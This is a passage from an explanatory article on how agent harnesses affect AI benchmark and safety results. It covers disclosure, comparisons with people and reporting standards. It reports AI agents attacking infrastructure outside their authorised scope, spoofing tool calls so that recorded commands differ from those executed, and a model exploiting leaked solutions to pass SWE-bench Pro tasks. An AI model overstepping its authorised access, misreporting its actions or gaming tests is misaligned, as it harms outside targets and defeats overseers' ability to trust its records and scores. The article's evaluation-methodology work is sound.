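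Gertler and colleagues want these records stored where the agent cannot edit them and compared with independent observations. They cite the investigation of OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, which found spoofed tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts examined, so some recorded commands differed from those the system executed.

The paper bases its eight components mainly on coding agents and treats wider use as a hypothesis. One of its examples of a harness effect is also weak. Opus 4.5 scored 2% on SWE-Bench Mobile with one harness and 12% with another, which the paper calls a sixfold difference. With 50 tasks, that is one success against six, and chance could plausibly explain the difference.

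### Cost, trade secrets and products sold as a unit

Testing every model in several harnesses can be expensive. The twelve Astra runs that ARC Prize reports on ARC-AGI-3 cost about $358,500 for one model in two harnesses, although the nine combinations in the experiment by Zhang, Xu and colleagues cost only $216. The potential expense is a good reason not to require every benchmark to test all combinations of model and harness, but it doesn't justify failing to disclose which harness produced a score.

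Developers may also regard the harness as a trade secret. Gertler and colleagues reply that developers could publish a structured description without releasing source code or private prompts, and let authorised auditors inspect the rest. They compare this with the lists of software components that helped make supply chains auditable in the United States. However, outsiders would not know what a private prompt told the model to do. A developer could publish a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the prompt, but this would only show that two runs used the same one.

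A third objection is that companies sell the model and harness together, so separating them is artificial. This is true for someone choosing which product to buy. Zhang, Xu and colleagues accept this but argue that scores presented as a ranking of models must isolate the model's contribution. Even a buyer needs to know the product's version, because the developer can change the harness without changing the model. The researchers also acknowledge that disclosure does not stop a developer from choosing the harness that favours its own model.

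Some laws already require related documentation. Gertler and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act requires automatic logging and makes developers of high-risk systems describe how the components fit together, how they tested the system and which changes they planned in advance. Laws in Colorado, California and South Korea impose other documentation or transparency duties. None of these laws prescribes a common record of the harness, so Gertler and colleagues expect pressure for one to come mainly from leaderboards and large customers.

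### Comparisons with people

An evaluator can compare people and agents with the same interface, with an interface that suits each, or as each would normally work. The results may differ because people and agents differ in at least four respects:

- **Display.** People playing ARC-AGI-3 see coloured pictures, while the official harness gives models text.
- **Tools.** Astra could run code in PRO-LONG, but ARC Prize's human testers could not.
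- **Practice.** ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public without selecting them for skill at puzzles. Many people have years of experience with other games, and a model may have learned from descriptions of similar games in training.
- **Pay.** ARC Prize paid its human testers, and a promise of money in a prompt is not equivalent.

Identical test conditions are not always fair. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, imagines giving a dog an intelligence test that works well for people. The dog would score zero, at least partly because it cannot read. A strict time limit could also favour the more able people but the less able models. Wang, Jiang and colleagues point out that fast processing is associated with high cognitive ability in people, whereas small language models usually respond faster than large ones without being more intelligent.

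Changing one condition at a time can show how much that condition affects scores. Suppose people complete 60% of a set of mazes without tools, and an agent that can run code completes 90%. If people complete 85% when they can run code too, tools probably explain most of the original gap. Without that second human test, the evaluator could claim only that the agent with tools did better than people without them.

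Cost comparisons can have the same kind of problem, because whether an agent is cheaper than a person can depend on which human cost the evaluator uses. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 per attempted game, before bonuses, mostly for their time and willingness to take part. It estimates that the energy their brains used would cost about 0.067 cents per game at electricity prices.

### Harness effects on safety tests

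A harness can also change how often an agent does something harmful. Gertler and colleagues cite a preliminary OpenAI result from an evaluation developed after the Hugging Face attack. Using a production harness and system prompt instead of OpenAI's research setup could reduce its models' tendency to attack infrastructure outside their authorised scope by more than a factor of 100.

This result comes from a single evaluation, which OpenAI reported about its own models. The harness and the system prompt changed together, so the comparison can't separate their effects. The prompt alone might have been enough, since more explicit instructions nearly eliminated Astra's attacks on outside targets in the UK AI Security Institute's tests. A low rate with the production harness is evidence about the product, but much weaker evidence about what the model would do for a customer who builds a different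 harness.

A harness can also hide an opportunity to misbehave. Morph describes a flaw in SWE-bench Pro, whose test environments contained each project's full history, including the correct solution. A user reported that Claude Opus 4.6 exploited this flaw in 21 of 100 tasks when run with mini-SWE-agent. The older SWE-agent hides the history from the list of files, so a model that never looks up the solution there may not have noticed that it was available.

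Evaluators should record attempts as well as successes. If an agent tries to attack outside targets in 20 runs and a permission rule blocks 19 of the attempts, the count of successful attacks is 1. That count reflects the protection the whole system provides, but the 20 attempts are better evidence of the model's tendency to attack.

How to combine results from several harnesses also depends on the risk. For a dangerous ability, the highest score matters most, because a determined user can look for a harness that works well. For a harmful tendency, an average can hide a high rate in one harness. If an agent misbehaves in 0.1% of runs with nine harnesses and 10% with a tenth, the average is about 1.1%, which greatly understates the risk for anyone using the tenth. The evaluator also has to keep the question format the same across harnesses.

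### What a report must state

The two scores for Claude Opus 4.5 show what readers need to know and how much can be missing:

| Information | 45.9%, from Scale Labs | 55.4%, in Quesma's chart |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model | claude-opus-4-5-20251101 | Opus 4.5 |
| Reasoning effort | Not listed | Not listed |
| Harness | SWE-agent, version not listed | Claude Code, version not listed |
| Tasks | 731 public tasks | Not listed |
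| Limits | 250 turns, or 50 for entries shown in grey | Not listed |
| Margin of error | 3.60 points | Not listed |
| Who ran the test | Scale | Self-reported |

A report also has to state the scoring rule, including how it counts cheating and technical failures. Morph describes a reported fault in which SWE-bench Pro's scoring software stopped waiting for slow tests after 60 seconds and marked the tasks as unsolved without showing an error. A reader who saw only the score would attribute these failures to the agent.

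The other details an evaluator needs to report depend on the claim. A comparison in a common harness needs the same settings for every model, or a list of the exceptions. For a claim about what a model can do, the evaluator needs to report how many harnesses they tried, how much effort went into each, and whether the final tasks were separate from those used in the search for a harness. A claim about a product needs the date and the default settings. Safety results need a list of the active safeguards, and comparisons with people need a description of the display, tools, practice and pay those people were given.

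For model A in the example, an interpretable result might read: "Model A solved 60% of 400 held-out tasks (95% confidence interval 55% to 65%). It had one attempt at each task, using version 2.3 of harness 1 with high reasoning effort and a limit of 250 turns. We chose this harness from four that we tried on 200 other tasks, and counted cheating and technical failures as unsolved." If the report also linked to the harness's full specification, another evaluator could repeat the test.
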